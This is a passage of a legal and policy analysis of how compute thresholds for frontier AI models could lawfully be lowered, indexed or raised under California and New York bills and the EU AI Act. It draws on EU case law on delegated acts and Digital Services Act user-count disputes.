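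An older precedent, *International Harvester Co. v. Kentucky* (1914), is more awkward for the reproduction-cost rule. Kentucky had made it a crime for combined companies to sell goods above their "real value", which the state's courts took to mean the price under fair competition and normal market conditions. The Supreme Court reversed a farm-machinery maker's convictions. Justice Holmes accepted that people must often judge matters of degree at their own risk. But he wrote that this law required "gifts that mankind does not possess", because sellers had to guess what buyers would have paid in a market that did not exist.

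Under the May 2024 version of SB 1047, developers would similarly have had to guess whether a planned model would match a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. When *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* appeared, the most capable known models had used 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer. Developers would therefore have been comparing a model they had not yet trained with one that nobody was known to have built, using benchmarks the bill did not name.

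The draft was still more defensible than Kentucky's law. It required only a reasonable expectation, and developers can make rough forecasts from smaller training runs. Later models above 10^26 might also have given them a real comparison, though only if a model from 2024 counted. A court would probably have refused to strike down the whole clause but let a developer with a borderline model argue that it could not have known. A large fine would have strengthened that argument.

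### Knowing before training starts

SB 53 requires the Department of Technology to consider whether a developer can know before training if the law will cover it. The department must also aim for simple definitions that outsiders can verify. A fixed schedule does well on all three criteria. Under the other designs, a developer's coverage may change during the training run.

Suppose the threshold is 5 × 10^25 FLOP in October 2028, when a developer starts a run of 4 × 10^25 that will end in February, and each year's threshold takes effect in January:

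| Design | What the developer can know in October |
|---|---|
| Fixed schedule, halving yearly | The threshold will be 2.5 × 10^25 in January, so the finished model will be covered |
| Re-estimated index | Unknown: a 10% efficiency gain gives about 4.5 × 10^25, which exempts the model, but a 50% gain gives about 3.3 × 10^25, which covers it |
| Reproduction-cost rule | Unknown, and a rival's discovery in December could settle it |

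Whether this uncertainty breaches due process depends on when the duties begin. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model. A developer that learns in January that its model is covered can still publish the report in time. It will have spent money on the model without knowing the full cost of releasing it, but businesses face that risk whenever laws change.

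A duty that applies during training is different, because a developer cannot comply with it after training ends. In November 2026 California's Government Operations Agency recommended emergency shutdown powers and independent safety testing through all stages of training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If the legislature tied such testing to a threshold that was lowered during a training run, it could penalise a developer for skipping tests that the law had not required at the time.

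Publishing the threshold solves much of the vagueness problem. Once an agency announces that it is 3.3 × 10^25, developers no longer have to estimate A(t) or guess a rival's methods, though they may still dispute the agency's calculation. A reproduction-cost rule therefore needs an official number much more than an index does. That number should also bind the state, because otherwise a prosecutor could argue that the compute needed to match the reference model had fallen further since the announcement.

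Lead time helps developers plan but makes the figure somewhat less accurate. If the agency publishes each figure six months before it takes effect, the figure will be as out of date on its first day as one delayed by six months of public comment. The agency could correct for this by projecting the trend six months ahead, but it would then have to defend a forecast.

The firmest protection is to apply the threshold in force when training began. SB 1047's final version did this for costs by having developers calculate them from cloud-computing prices at the start of training. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act needs such a clause while the threshold stays at 10^26. If a legislature made the threshold fall without one, an unchanged model could become a "frontier model" years after its release.

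Under a freeze, developers could begin runs early to lock in a higher threshold, or keep improving an old model instead of starting a new one. Both states' acts count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP crosses the present threshold if its developer adds another 2 × 10^25. A drafter could make the freeze expire after a year, and then apply the threshold then in force to the model's total compute whenever the developer materially modifies it.

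The drafter could also protect honest mistakes about the threshold. Both acts excuse a false statement about catastrophic risk if the developer made it reasonably and in good faith, but neither extends that defence to a developer that wrongly thought its model fell below the threshold. A law with a moving threshold could extend it to a developer that kept records of its compute estimate and relied on the latest published figure. The developer would lose the defence once it learned that its run had exceeded the threshold.

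## The EU AI Act: how far the Commission may change the 10^25 threshold

California and New York leave changes to their compute thresholds to their legislatures. The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission, the EU's executive, the power to change the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and requires it to do so when necessary. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power, although experts and governments have been asking it to for more than a year. Most of them want a higher threshold, and the Act's wording supports raising the threshold better than it supports continually lowering it.

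### What happens above 10^25

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", who must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

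Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. So compute is only evidence of these capabilities in the EU, whereas in California it is the legal test. The EU's standard for high-impact capabilities also changes whenever the leading developers release a better model.

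A provider can contest the classification, but it carries the burden of proof. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the threshold or will pass it. With the notice, it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

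It is less clear what the provider has to disprove. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that a model must show systemic risk as well as high-impact capabilities, because the Act defines the two separately. On that reading, a provider could accept that its model is as capable as the most advanced models and still argue that it has too few users to endanger the EU market or the public. The opposing argument is that Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it meets "any" of its conditions, and high-impact capabilities are one of them.

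Timing also makes the presumption hard to rebut. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that developers typically know one to three weeks before the main training run starts that a model will pass the threshold. Nobody can test the model at that point, so the provider would have to argue from its design or from similar existing models.

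The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) proposes this for ESM3, a protein model trained with about 10^24 FLOP. This power weakens the case for lowering the general threshold, because the Commission can reach one unusually efficient model without covering every other model trained with the same amount of compute. But it has to find out about the model first, and then justify each decision separately.

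### The power and its vetoes

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds, and to supplement the benchmarks and indicators, when necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The provision gives algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as examples of relevant developments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the provision contains no formula for automatic adjustment.

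The Commission therefore has a duty, but it also has to judge when the duty arises. EU governments and the Parliament can sue the Commission for failing to act. Sweden won such a case in 2015, after the Commission missed a legal deadline for a delegated act on hormone-disrupting chemicals in pesticides and disinfectants. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so a government that sued over the compute threshold would have to show that 10^25 was so clearly out of date that the Commission could not reasonably leave it unchanged.

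Article 97 sets the terms on which the Commission holds the power:

| Control | Rule for the compute threshold |
|---|---|
| Duration | Five years from 1 August 2024, then renewed automatically unless Parliament or Council opposes renewal at least three months before the end |
| Objection | A delegated act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor Council objects within three months, and either can extend this by three months |
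| Early approval | The act can take effect sooner if both say they will not object |
| Revocation | Parliament or Council can withdraw the power at any time, but delegated acts already in force remain valid |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act in July 2026, two years after the Act came into force. It left Article 51 unchanged, including the threshold and the Commission's power to change it. It replaced the three paragraphs of Article 97 that contain the rules on this power, but only to add two unrelated powers to the list. The Commission's power over the threshold keeps its original start date and controls.

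### What only the legislature may decide

A delegated act cannot change or add to the essential elements of a law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what that means in *Parliament v Council* (C-355/10) in 2012. The Council had adopted rules for patrols at sea under a power to supplement the EU's border code. The rules allowed border guards to stop and search ships and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Court annulled the rules. It held that the legislature must make political choices, which require weighing conflicting interests, and must also be involved when powers interfere this much with fundamental rights.

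The Court also held that legislators alone cannot decide what is essential, because judges must be able to check that decision against objective factors. The Commission's power to amend the threshold under Article 51(3) therefore does not prove that the threshold is non-essential. Still, the 10^25 figure is probably not essential, because it creates a presumption that a provider can rebut, and the Act provides for the number to change. The political choice was to place heavier duties on the most advanced models than on the rest.

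A very large cut could undo that choice. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP as an indication that a model is general-purpose. If the threshold for systemic risk fell to the same level, nearly every general-purpose model would be presumed to carry systemic risk, which would largely erase the distinction legislators drew between the two categories. A threshold that started at 10^25 and halved every year would reach 10^23 in less than seven years.

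A dispute over car emissions raised the question of whether a number can be an essential element of a law, but did not settle it. EU legislators had limited nitrogen oxides from diesel cars to 80 milligrams per kilometre. When the Commission introduced tests on real roads, it allowed cars to emit 168 at first and 120 later. Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, and in 2018 the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, held that the Commission had changed an essential element. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities had no right to sue, so it never ruled on the limit itself. The case helps a challenger to the AI Act threshold only a little, because legislators had not given the Commission power to amend the 80-milligram limit.

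The wording of a delegation also matters. In *Parliament v Commission* (C-286/14), decided in 2016, a regulation on infrastructure funding let the Commission "detail" the spending priorities. The Commission did so by adding a new part to the regulation's annex. The Court of Justice annulled the Commission's act because a power to give detail is a power to supplement a law, not to amend it. An act that supplements a law must stay separate from it and respect everything in it. An act that amends a law can change or delete the non-essential provisions that the delegation covers.

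Article 51(3) lets the Commission "amend" the thresholds, so it can replace 10^25 with another number. The Commission may only "supplement" the benchmarks and indicators, so it would have to put a new capability test in a separate act and keep it consistent with the rest of the AI Act. It probably could not abolish the compute presumption and rely on benchmarks alone. The drafting may cause trouble because the Commission may amend the thresholds "listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 lists no number. The Commission might claim that this lets it add one, such as a minimum benchmark score, though its power to supplement would be a more natural basis.

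Essential elements can also restrict the Commission's choice of measurement method. A 2010 directive required energy labels to show consumers how much energy a product consumes during use. The Commission's label for vacuum cleaners relied on tests with an empty dust container, and Dyson objected that cleaners can perform worse as they fill up. The Court of Justice held in 2017 that information about actual use was an essential element, so the Commission had to choose a method as close to real conditions as possible. The General Court annulled the labelling regulation in 2018 (*Dyson v Commission*, T-544/13 RENV).

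Dyson then claimed about €176 million in damages and lost, because the courts did not consider the Commission's mistake serious enough. A developer might likewise get an unlawful threshold annulled and still bear the costs of having complied with it.

The Commission fared much better in a more recent case, *Austria v Commission* (T-625/22). EU legislators had created a taxonomy, a list of economic activities that count as sustainable investments, and left the technical criteria to delegated acts. In 2022 the Commission used a delegated act to include some nuclear and gas projects. Austria argued, among other things, that this exceeded the Commission's powers. The General Court dismissed the whole case in September 2025. It held that the legislature had validly given the Commission this power and that the Commission had stayed within it. It also accepted the Commission's view that both kinds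 of energy can help limit climate change under certain conditions.

If the legislature can leave a choice as controversial as nuclear power to a delegated act, it can surely do the same for a change in the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. The Commission risks annulment only if it departs from the legislature's stated purpose, as it did in *Dyson*. The purpose of the AI Act's threshold is to identify models that match the most advanced ones.

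### Up or down?

Article 51(3) seems to allow the Commission to raise or lower the threshold, because its two examples support opposite changes. Algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower it. More efficient hardware does not change how many operations a capability takes, but it makes each operation cheaper, so more developers can afford to pass 10^25. That is a reason to raise the threshold if it is supposed to single out the leading developers.

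How far the threshold should move depends on how one reads "state of the art". The 10^25 figure dates from 2023. If the threshold had since tracked a fixed level of capability, and the compute needed to reach that level had halved every year, it would have fallen to 1.25 × 10^24 after three years. If it had instead kept pace with the largest training runs, at the fourfold yearly growth that Heim and Koessler estimate, it would have risen to 6.4 × 10^26, which is 512 times the first result.

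The definition of high-impact capabilities supports the higher figure, because it compares a model with today's leading models, not those of 2023. Under this reading, efficiency gains count only if they came after the leading models appeared. Suppose the most advanced model took 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and better methods then let a rival match it with 2 × 10^26. The Commission would have good reason to lower a threshold of 4 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26. If the leading developer then used the same methods and 10^27 FLOP to train a stronger model, the Commission would have good reason to raise the threshold again.

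A threshold below 10^25 is much harder to justify in this way. Some models have already been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could match one of those only if its developer's methods were at least 20 times as efficient. That may happen occasionally, particularly when a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, but it would not support a presumption about every model trained with that much compute.

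All three designs for a falling threshold fit the Act badly because they track a fixed capability. After a few years, a threshold tied to a 2023 model would cover models far behind the leaders, and the Act would presume that they match the most advanced ones. A provider could challenge this as Dyson challenged testing with an empty dust container. The Commission would answer that providers can rebut the presumption, but the Act describes a successful rebuttal as an exception, and most of the newly covered providers would need to make one.

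A serious policy argument on the other side is that a model that can help someone make a biological weapon is still dangerous after a better model comes out. EU legislators could address this by defining high-impact capabilities as a fixed level. Until they do, the Commission can designate individual models. In doing so, it must consider criteria such as a model's users and its range of inputs and outputs, as well as its compute.

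The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, supports the comparative reading. It describes the threshold as meant to capture the most advanced models, and adds that which models belong in the class may also change as society adapts to more powerful AI. This second reason for change has weaker support in the law, because Article 51(3) refers to technological developments and the state of the art. When society learns to cope with a model, neither has changed unless better defensive technology helped it cope.

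The regulator's limited capacity is also a weak basis for raising the threshold. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to examine hundreds of models a year thoroughly. But Article 51(3) does not mention the regulator's workload, so the Commission would be wise to base an increase on evidence that models just above 10^25 are no longer near the frontier.

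### The campaign for a higher number

France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold in 2025 to reduce the burden on their own companies. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that other experts, including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of the technology's dangers, also supported revising the threshold and wanted a rebuttal mechanism. Article 52 already has one, so they presumably wanted something broader. The Commission planned to brief governments in September 2025 and preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider reform of digital rules, which may explain why the Digital Omnibus left the threshold unchanged.

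Erben and colleagues made the most detailed proposal that October. They recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, because 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They aimed to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advised against using the threshold to track a fixed capability. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10^25 between August 2025 and August 2026 were extremely uncertain, ranging from 25 to 2,007.

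Erben and colleagues would lower the threshold only as a last resort, since a lower number could cover many old models. They accept that this may become necessary if methods improve faster than training runs grow. They suggest that the law may then need an extra condition, such as a cut-off based on when a developer built the model. The Commission's research service published the study, but the recommendations come from outside experts and do not represent the Commission's position.

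Others doubted that any single number could work. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticised the compute thresholds as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does, not how it is built. That criticism is a matter for the legislature, because the Commission can change the threshold but probably cannot replace compute as the measure.

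In early 2026 the Commission seemed ready to act on the compute threshold. An internal note listed a review of it among the year's priorities for the AI Act, while work on the criteria for systemic risk became a lower priority (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By April, however, the Commission had not committed to an update. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months, and that experts and governments had urged a change.

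Enforcement began in August 2026 with the threshold at 10^25. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's guide to the law, still showed that figure in late November. If the Commission adopted a delegated act in December 2026, the normal objection period would end in March 2027, and an extension could delay the change until June.

### One objection for a whole series of thresholds

An automatic formula would have avoided this delay. The Commission could try to write one into a delegated act, replacing the 10^25 figure in Article 51 with one that changes each year. Nobody appears to have asked an EU court whether this is lawful, so the answer must be inferred from the purpose of the controls in Article 97.

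A fixed schedule has the best chance of being upheld. If the act listed a threshold for each of the next three years, Parliament and Council would see every number before deciding whether to object. An opponent could still argue that Article 51(3) allows an amendment only "when necessary", and that the Commission cannot know in 2027 what will be necessary in 2029. Judge Jordan, in Texas, made a similar argument against the automatic overtime index. The EU's taxonomy gives the Commission some support, because its delegated act also set a future date on which rules would tighten. Gas plants could qualify under a looser emissions limit only if they received a permit by the end of 2030. The General Court upheld that act, although the date was not the focus of the case.

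An index is more vulnerable to legal challenge because Parliament and the Council could object only to the method. They could not block the figures it later produced, even though each one would change who owes duties under the AI Act. The Commission would in effect have given itself a second, easier way to amend the law.

The Court of Justice rejected something similar in *Parliament v Council* (C-133/06), decided in 2008. The Council had adopted a directive on asylum that let it draw up lists of safe countries later, under a procedure that gave Parliament less say than the Treaty did. The Court held that an institution cannot create such a procedure for itself. The case concerned legislation, not delegated acts, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to the Commission, which has only the power that the legislature delegates to it.

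The Commission's best reply is that adopting the formula would be the amendment, and each yearly figure would only apply it. As with the American overtime index, this is persuasive only if an outsider could calculate the figure from the rule and public data.

Revocation would also be much less effective. If Parliament revoked the power because it disliked how the threshold was changing, the delegated act would remain valid and its formula would keep changing the threshold. The Commission could no longer correct the formula, because it would have lost the power to amend the threshold. Only new legislation could stop the changes, unless the act had an expiry date.

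Companies normally have two months from an act's publication to challenge it directly, so a developer founded in 2029 could not directly challenge a formula published in 2027. It could still argue that the formula was unlawful if the Commission fined it, but it would have to risk the fine first.

The Commission could avoid most of these difficulties by using the formula only to prepare a new delegated act each year. Parliament and Council could then object to any new threshold. If the right threshold halves every year, a three-month wait for objections would leave each new threshold about 19% too high when it took effect. Both institutions could shorten the wait by saying early that they will not object, which they might do for a routine update.

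The legislature could also put the formula into Article 51 itself. It has done this for the EU's emissions trading system, where the cap on emissions falls each year by a percentage written into the directive. If legislators chose an index, they would settle the main political question by deciding which capability it follows. The Commission would then only have to calculate the result, and that calculation would be much easier to defend as a non-essential detail.

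### Who may calculate an index

The Commission may not want to measure algorithmic progress itself. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* points out that having the power to revise thresholds quickly does not settle how a panel of experts would choose the new number. If the experts' choice took effect automatically, it would also raise a problem under a doctrine that dates from the EU's beginnings.

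In the 1950s the High Authority, the Commission's forerunner for coal and steel, let two private-law agencies in Brussels run a fund that evened out the price of scrap metal. The agencies' calculations determined how much each steelmaker had to pay. Meroni, an Italian company, challenged its bill, and in *Meroni v High Authority* (9/56) the Court of Justice annulled the decision ordering it to pay in 1958. The Court held that an institution may delegate only clearly defined executive powers, which it must be able to supervise by objective criteria. An institution may not delegate wide discretion, because the outside body would then be making policy in its place. The agencies did more than apply the High Authority's rules.

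A later case, *Romano* (98/80), also concerned numbers, in this case the exchange rates used to calculate the pensions of people who had worked in several countries. A committee of government representatives had decided which rates national authorities should use. The Court held in 1981 that the Council could not empower such a committee to adopt acts with the force of law, so the committee's decision could guide the authorities but not bind them.

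The Court has since been less strict with official EU agencies. In 2014, in *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (C-270/12), it upheld the European Securities and Markets Authority's power to restrict short selling (a way of betting that a share price will fall). The agency could act only if it found a threat to the financial system or to orderly markets, and it had to consult other bodies and consider listed factors. The Court thought these conditions limited the agency's discretion enough and that courts could review its decisions.

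Under these cases, a delegated act could not safely tie the threshold to whatever efficiency gain a private research group publishes next, because that would give the group the wide discretion that *Meroni* forbids. The arrangement would be easier to defend if the legislature gave the calculation to an EU agency and specified the models, benchmarks and statistical method in the law. The Commission probably could not arrange this alone, because Article 51(3) gives it the power to amend the threshold and does not mention passing that power on.

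The Commission could still seek outside advice, such as a yearly estimate from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts or from a private group. As with the American telephone fund, the Commission would have to adopt the figure itself, and it should give its own reasons in case the estimate turns out to be wrong. It could also use its own Joint Research Centre, which would avoid delegating to an outside body.

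The cost of measuring efficiency may be a greater obstacle than *Meroni*. Erben and colleagues write that experiments at the scale of the leading models are prohibitively expensive. They ask whether the enforcement authorities could set aside resources for smaller, targeted studies that train models with and without a particular improvement and compare the results. Without that evidence, whoever calculated the index would depend largely on what developers chose to disclose, and developers would know that their disclosures could move the threshold.

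## The EU's user-number thresholds: measuring methods and legal certainty

The EU already has a law whose threshold the Commission must keep in line with an outside statistic, the EU's population. The Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms and search engines, puts its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population. Companies have gone to court over how to count those users, and the resulting judgments are probably the best guide to how EU courts would treat an official measure of algorithmic progress.

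### A number tied to the population

After the Commission designates a service above the threshold, the service must, among other things, assess the risks it poses to society, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*.

Article 33 specifies when the Commission must change the 45 million figure and what the new figure must be. If the EU's population has grown or shrunk by at least 5% since 2020, or since the last change, the Commission must adopt a delegated act with a new threshold:

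new threshold = 10% of the current EU population, rounded to a whole million

The population was about 447 million in 2020, so the Commission would have to act if the population rose to about 470 million or fell to about 425 million. At 470 million, the threshold would become 47 million users. In early 2025 the population was about 450 million, less than 1% above the 2020 level.

The rule for adjusting the user threshold leaves the Commission almost nothing to decide. The legislature chose the percentage, the trigger and the rounding, and the EU's statistical office counts the population for many other purposes. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission must judge both when a change is necessary and how large it should be. Yet the legislature required a delegated act for each new user threshold, so Parliament and Council can object even though the change is little more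 than a multiplication. A compute index whose figures took effect without a further act would give the Commission more freedom than it has over a population count.

The 5% trigger would not suit compute. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, it falls by 5% in 27 days. A 5% change would also be too small to distinguish from measurement error. A 50% trigger would require about one delegated act a year.

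### The fee cases

Users are harder to count than residents. The Digital Services Act lets the Commission adopt a counting method by delegated act, but it had not done so when the disputes reached court. Platforms therefore chose their own methods. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, complained that some had reported visitors while others had reported logged-in customers.

The lack of a common method for counting users became a problem when the Commission began charging the largest services a yearly fee for supervising them. The Act requires each fee to be proportionate to the service's user numbers, and requires the Commission to lay down the "detailed methodology" for setting it in a delegated act. The Commission adopted that delegated act in March 2023. Its formula depended on user numbers, but the delegated act was vague about where those numbers would come from. They could come from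 the platforms' reports, information the Commission had requested, or any other information it had.

In November 2023 the Commission decided that the platforms' own figures were too inconsistent to compare. It estimated every platform's users by a common method, using data from two private firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. It then attached a description of the method to the implementing act that set each company's fee.

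Meta and TikTok sued, and the General Court annulled their fee decisions on 10 September 2025 because the Commission had put its method for counting users in the wrong kind of act. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court reasoned that the fee had to be proportionate to user numbers, so the counting method was an "essential and indispensable element" of setting it. The Act required a delegated act for the details of setting the fee, so the method had to be in one. By attaching the method to individual decisions instead, the Commission had avoided consulting national experts and giving Parliament and Council a chance to object. The court had no objection to a common method or to private data. It thought the Commission had good reason to doubt that the platforms' methods were consistent, and that a common method would treat them equally.

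The court called the method "essential" only in the sense that nobody could calculate the fee without it. If the court had meant "essential" in the sense of Article 290, the Commission could not have set the method even by delegated act.

The Commission argued that the attachment merely explained its reasoning, but the court answered that the attachment was a long, general document that applied to every platform. The Commission also warned that a detailed method in a delegated act might need updating every year as estimation techniques improved. The court was not persuaded, because the Digital Services Act lists technical developments as a reason to use delegated acts. Finally, the Commission argued that it had to protect business secrets, but the attached method did not contain any.

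TikTok did not get an immediate refund, because the court kept the fee decision in effect until the Commission replaced it. The Commission had to do so within 12 months of the judgment becoming final. The court had found nothing wrong with TikTok's obligation to pay a fee, and thought immediate refunds could leave the Commission without the money to supervise platforms. A spokesperson at first said the Commission had 12 months to adopt a delegated act, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Instead the Commission appealed, according to MLex's *Meta and TikTok supervisory fee wins appealed by EU Commission* (2026), so the 12 months have not begun. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) listed the two appeals among eleven pending cases about the fees at the end of March. The Court of Justice does not appear to have decided either appeal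 by early December 2026.

### Measuring algorithmic progress by the same rules

If the AI Act's threshold followed an index, it would depend on the measured efficiency gain, A(t), as the fee depends on user numbers. If the Commission adopted a delegated act setting the threshold at 10^25 FLOP divided by "the measured efficiency gain", but chose the tests and the statistical method in a separate yearly decision, it would repeat the mistake it made with TikTok. The delegated act itself would have to specify how to select the models, which tests to use and how to turn the results into a number. It would not need to include every line of code, because the court required only "sufficiently detailed elements" of the method.

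The comparison is inexact because the Digital Services Act expressly requires a detailed method and Article 51(3) does not. But Article 51(3) does require any change to the threshold to be made by delegated act. The court's concern about avoiding scrutiny seems at least as strong when a measurement determines who owes duties as when it determines how much each company pays.

The Commission's argument about yearly updates would be more convincing for AI, because tests of AI models go out of date quickly and each replacement would need a new delegated act and the usual three-month wait. A drafter could reduce this problem by listing reserve tests in the original act and the score at which each would come into use.

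Measurement errors also matter less for the fee than for a compute threshold. The court pointed out that the fee depends on a platform's number of users relative to the others, so a method that overcounts everyone by 10% changes nobody's share. An overestimate of A(t), however, lowers the threshold itself. The remedy might differ too. A court could reasonably keep an unlawful threshold in force for a developer whose model would be far above any plausible replacement. But a developer just above the line may owe duties only because of the unlawful method, and the argument that preserved TikTok's fee would not apply.

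### What legal certainty requires

EU courts apply the requirement of clear, precise and foreseeable rules more strictly when a rule can cost someone money. In *Könecke* (117/83), a 1984 case about farm subsidies, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

A rule can meet this standard and still be hard to interpret. In *Rosneft* (C-72/15, 2017), a Russian oil company argued that EU sanctions were too vague to support criminal penalties. The Court answered that a law can be foreseeable even if a company needs legal advice to understand it.

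An unclear compute threshold could be expensive for providers, because the AI Act's maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum would be €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover, and €15 million, or 30% of turnover, for a startup with €50 million. The Commission can fine a provider only if it broke the rules intentionally or negligently, so a provider that had no way to know the threshold would have a defence, though it would presumably have to show that it had tried to find out.

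The EU must also publish a rule before enforcing it against anyone. In 2005, security staff at Vienna airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because he had tennis rackets in his hand luggage. An EU regulation banned certain objects from aircraft cabins, but the list was in an annex the EU had kept secret. In 2009, the Court of Justice held in *Heinrich* (C-345/06) that the unpublished annex could not bind passengers. The Commission therefore could not enforce a threshold it had not published, although it could keep developers' training data confidential.

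A rule also cannot normally take effect before its publication. In 1979, the Court held in *Racke* (98/78) that exceptions are allowed only if the rule's purpose demands it and the EU respects people's legitimate expectations. It accepted that import charges meant to offset currency movements could apply from shortly before publication. That exception would be hard to use for a compute threshold, because duties to evaluate and protect a model can still work well if they start a few weeks later.

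### Zalando and Amazon

Zalando's case tested a user threshold against the principle of legal certainty. Zalando sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers, and only the sales by other sellers make it an online platform in law. It had 83.3 million monthly users. Because other sellers accounted for 37% of sales by value, Zalando multiplied its user count by that share and reported about 30.8 million platform users, well below the threshold of 45 million. The Commission counted all 83.3 million and designated it in April 2023.

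The General Court dismissed Zalando's challenge on 3 September 2025 (T-348/23). According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's monthly digest, it held that a user is anyone exposed to other sellers' information, whether or not they buy anything. Zalando showed its own products and other sellers' products on the same pages and could not tell which users had seen which, so the Commission could presume that everyone had seen the other sellers' products.

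Zalando based its legal certainty argument partly on the German text of the Act, which seemed to count only users domiciled in the EU. The court looked at the other language versions and found that the test was whether people were in the EU when they used the site. It added that Zalando had read the rule correctly in its own count. Zalando also argued that platforms could undercount, for example when users refused cookies. The court replied that the Act sometimes allows a platform to overcount, but never to undercount, and that each platform must choose a reliable method.

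The lack of an official counting method did not help Zalando either. *Zalando v Commission* (2025), an analysis by the Irish law firm A&L Goodbody, explains that legal certainty does not require a rule to remove all doubt about its meaning. The firm thought the ruling had reduced the pressure on the Commission to write a method, but the fee judgments, issued the day after the analysis, increased it again.

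The two results are compatible because a different party counts the users in each case. For designation, a platform counts its own users, and under the Act the Commission "may" set a method. The Commission did the counting for the fee, and there the Act provides that it "shall" set one. An AI developer's training compute is more like the user count in *Zalando*, because the developer has the records. It probably could not escape its duties by complaining that no official method exists. The efficiency gain is more like the count behind the fee, because a developer cannot choose A(t) for itself.

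*Zalando* was also an easy case in one respect, because the company had nearly twice as many users as the threshold. A platform that counted 46 million users by one reasonable method and 44 million by another would have a better argument than Zalando did. In *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech*, Brandstätter (August 2026) wrote that the choice of method could still decide whether smaller and hybrid services cross the threshold.

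Amazon, by contrast, accepted in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) that its shop had more than 45 million users, but argued that the threshold violated its fundamental rights, including the freedom to run a business and equal treatment. It said that small marketplaces were more likely to sell illegal goods, and that the legislature could have judged platforms by their nature and effects as well as their size. The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. It would overturn the legislature's choice only if that choice was manifestly inappropriate, and it reasoned that a larger platform can expose more people to illegal goods even if the platform has been careful so far.

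The judgment also supports the use of simple numerical thresholds. When the Commission drafted the law, it considered qualitative criteria but thought case-by-case decisions could create legal uncertainty and take longer. The court agreed that such criteria would have delayed the duties and used up the Commission's resources. By that reasoning, EU courts would probably accept a compute threshold even though some models below it are more dangerous than some above it.

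Both companies have appealed. Zalando's six grounds include legal certainty and the presumption about what its users saw, according to MLex's *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal* (2026). *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February. Neither appeal appears to have led to a judgment by early December 2026.

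### Applying the test to the three designs

A fixed schedule satisfies legal certainty almost by definition. A provider may dislike the numbers, but that is a complaint about proportionality.

A re-estimated index is less predictable but probably still lawful if the Commission publishes each figure before it applies. Legal certainty does not entitle companies to a law that stays the same. In *Delacre* (C-350/88, 1990), biscuit makers objected when the Commission cut a subsidy for butter. The Court held that traders cannot expect a situation to last if the institutions have discretion to change it. The AI Act provides that its threshold will change, so a prudent provider should plan for that. The position would be different if the index applied as soon as somebody calculated it, because a provider could then be breaking the law over a number it had never seen. This is close to what happened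 to Heinrich.

A reproduction-cost rule is the most open to challenge if providers must work out the threshold themselves. The threshold depends on methods that rivals keep secret, so legal advice would not help in the way the Court expected in *Rosneft*. The reasoning in *Zalando* would not support the rule either, because Zalando had access to its own traffic data. A cautious provider would assume the lowest plausible threshold to avoid a fine, and so comply with a stricter rule than the legislature had written. As under American law, an official published figure would remove most of this difficulty.

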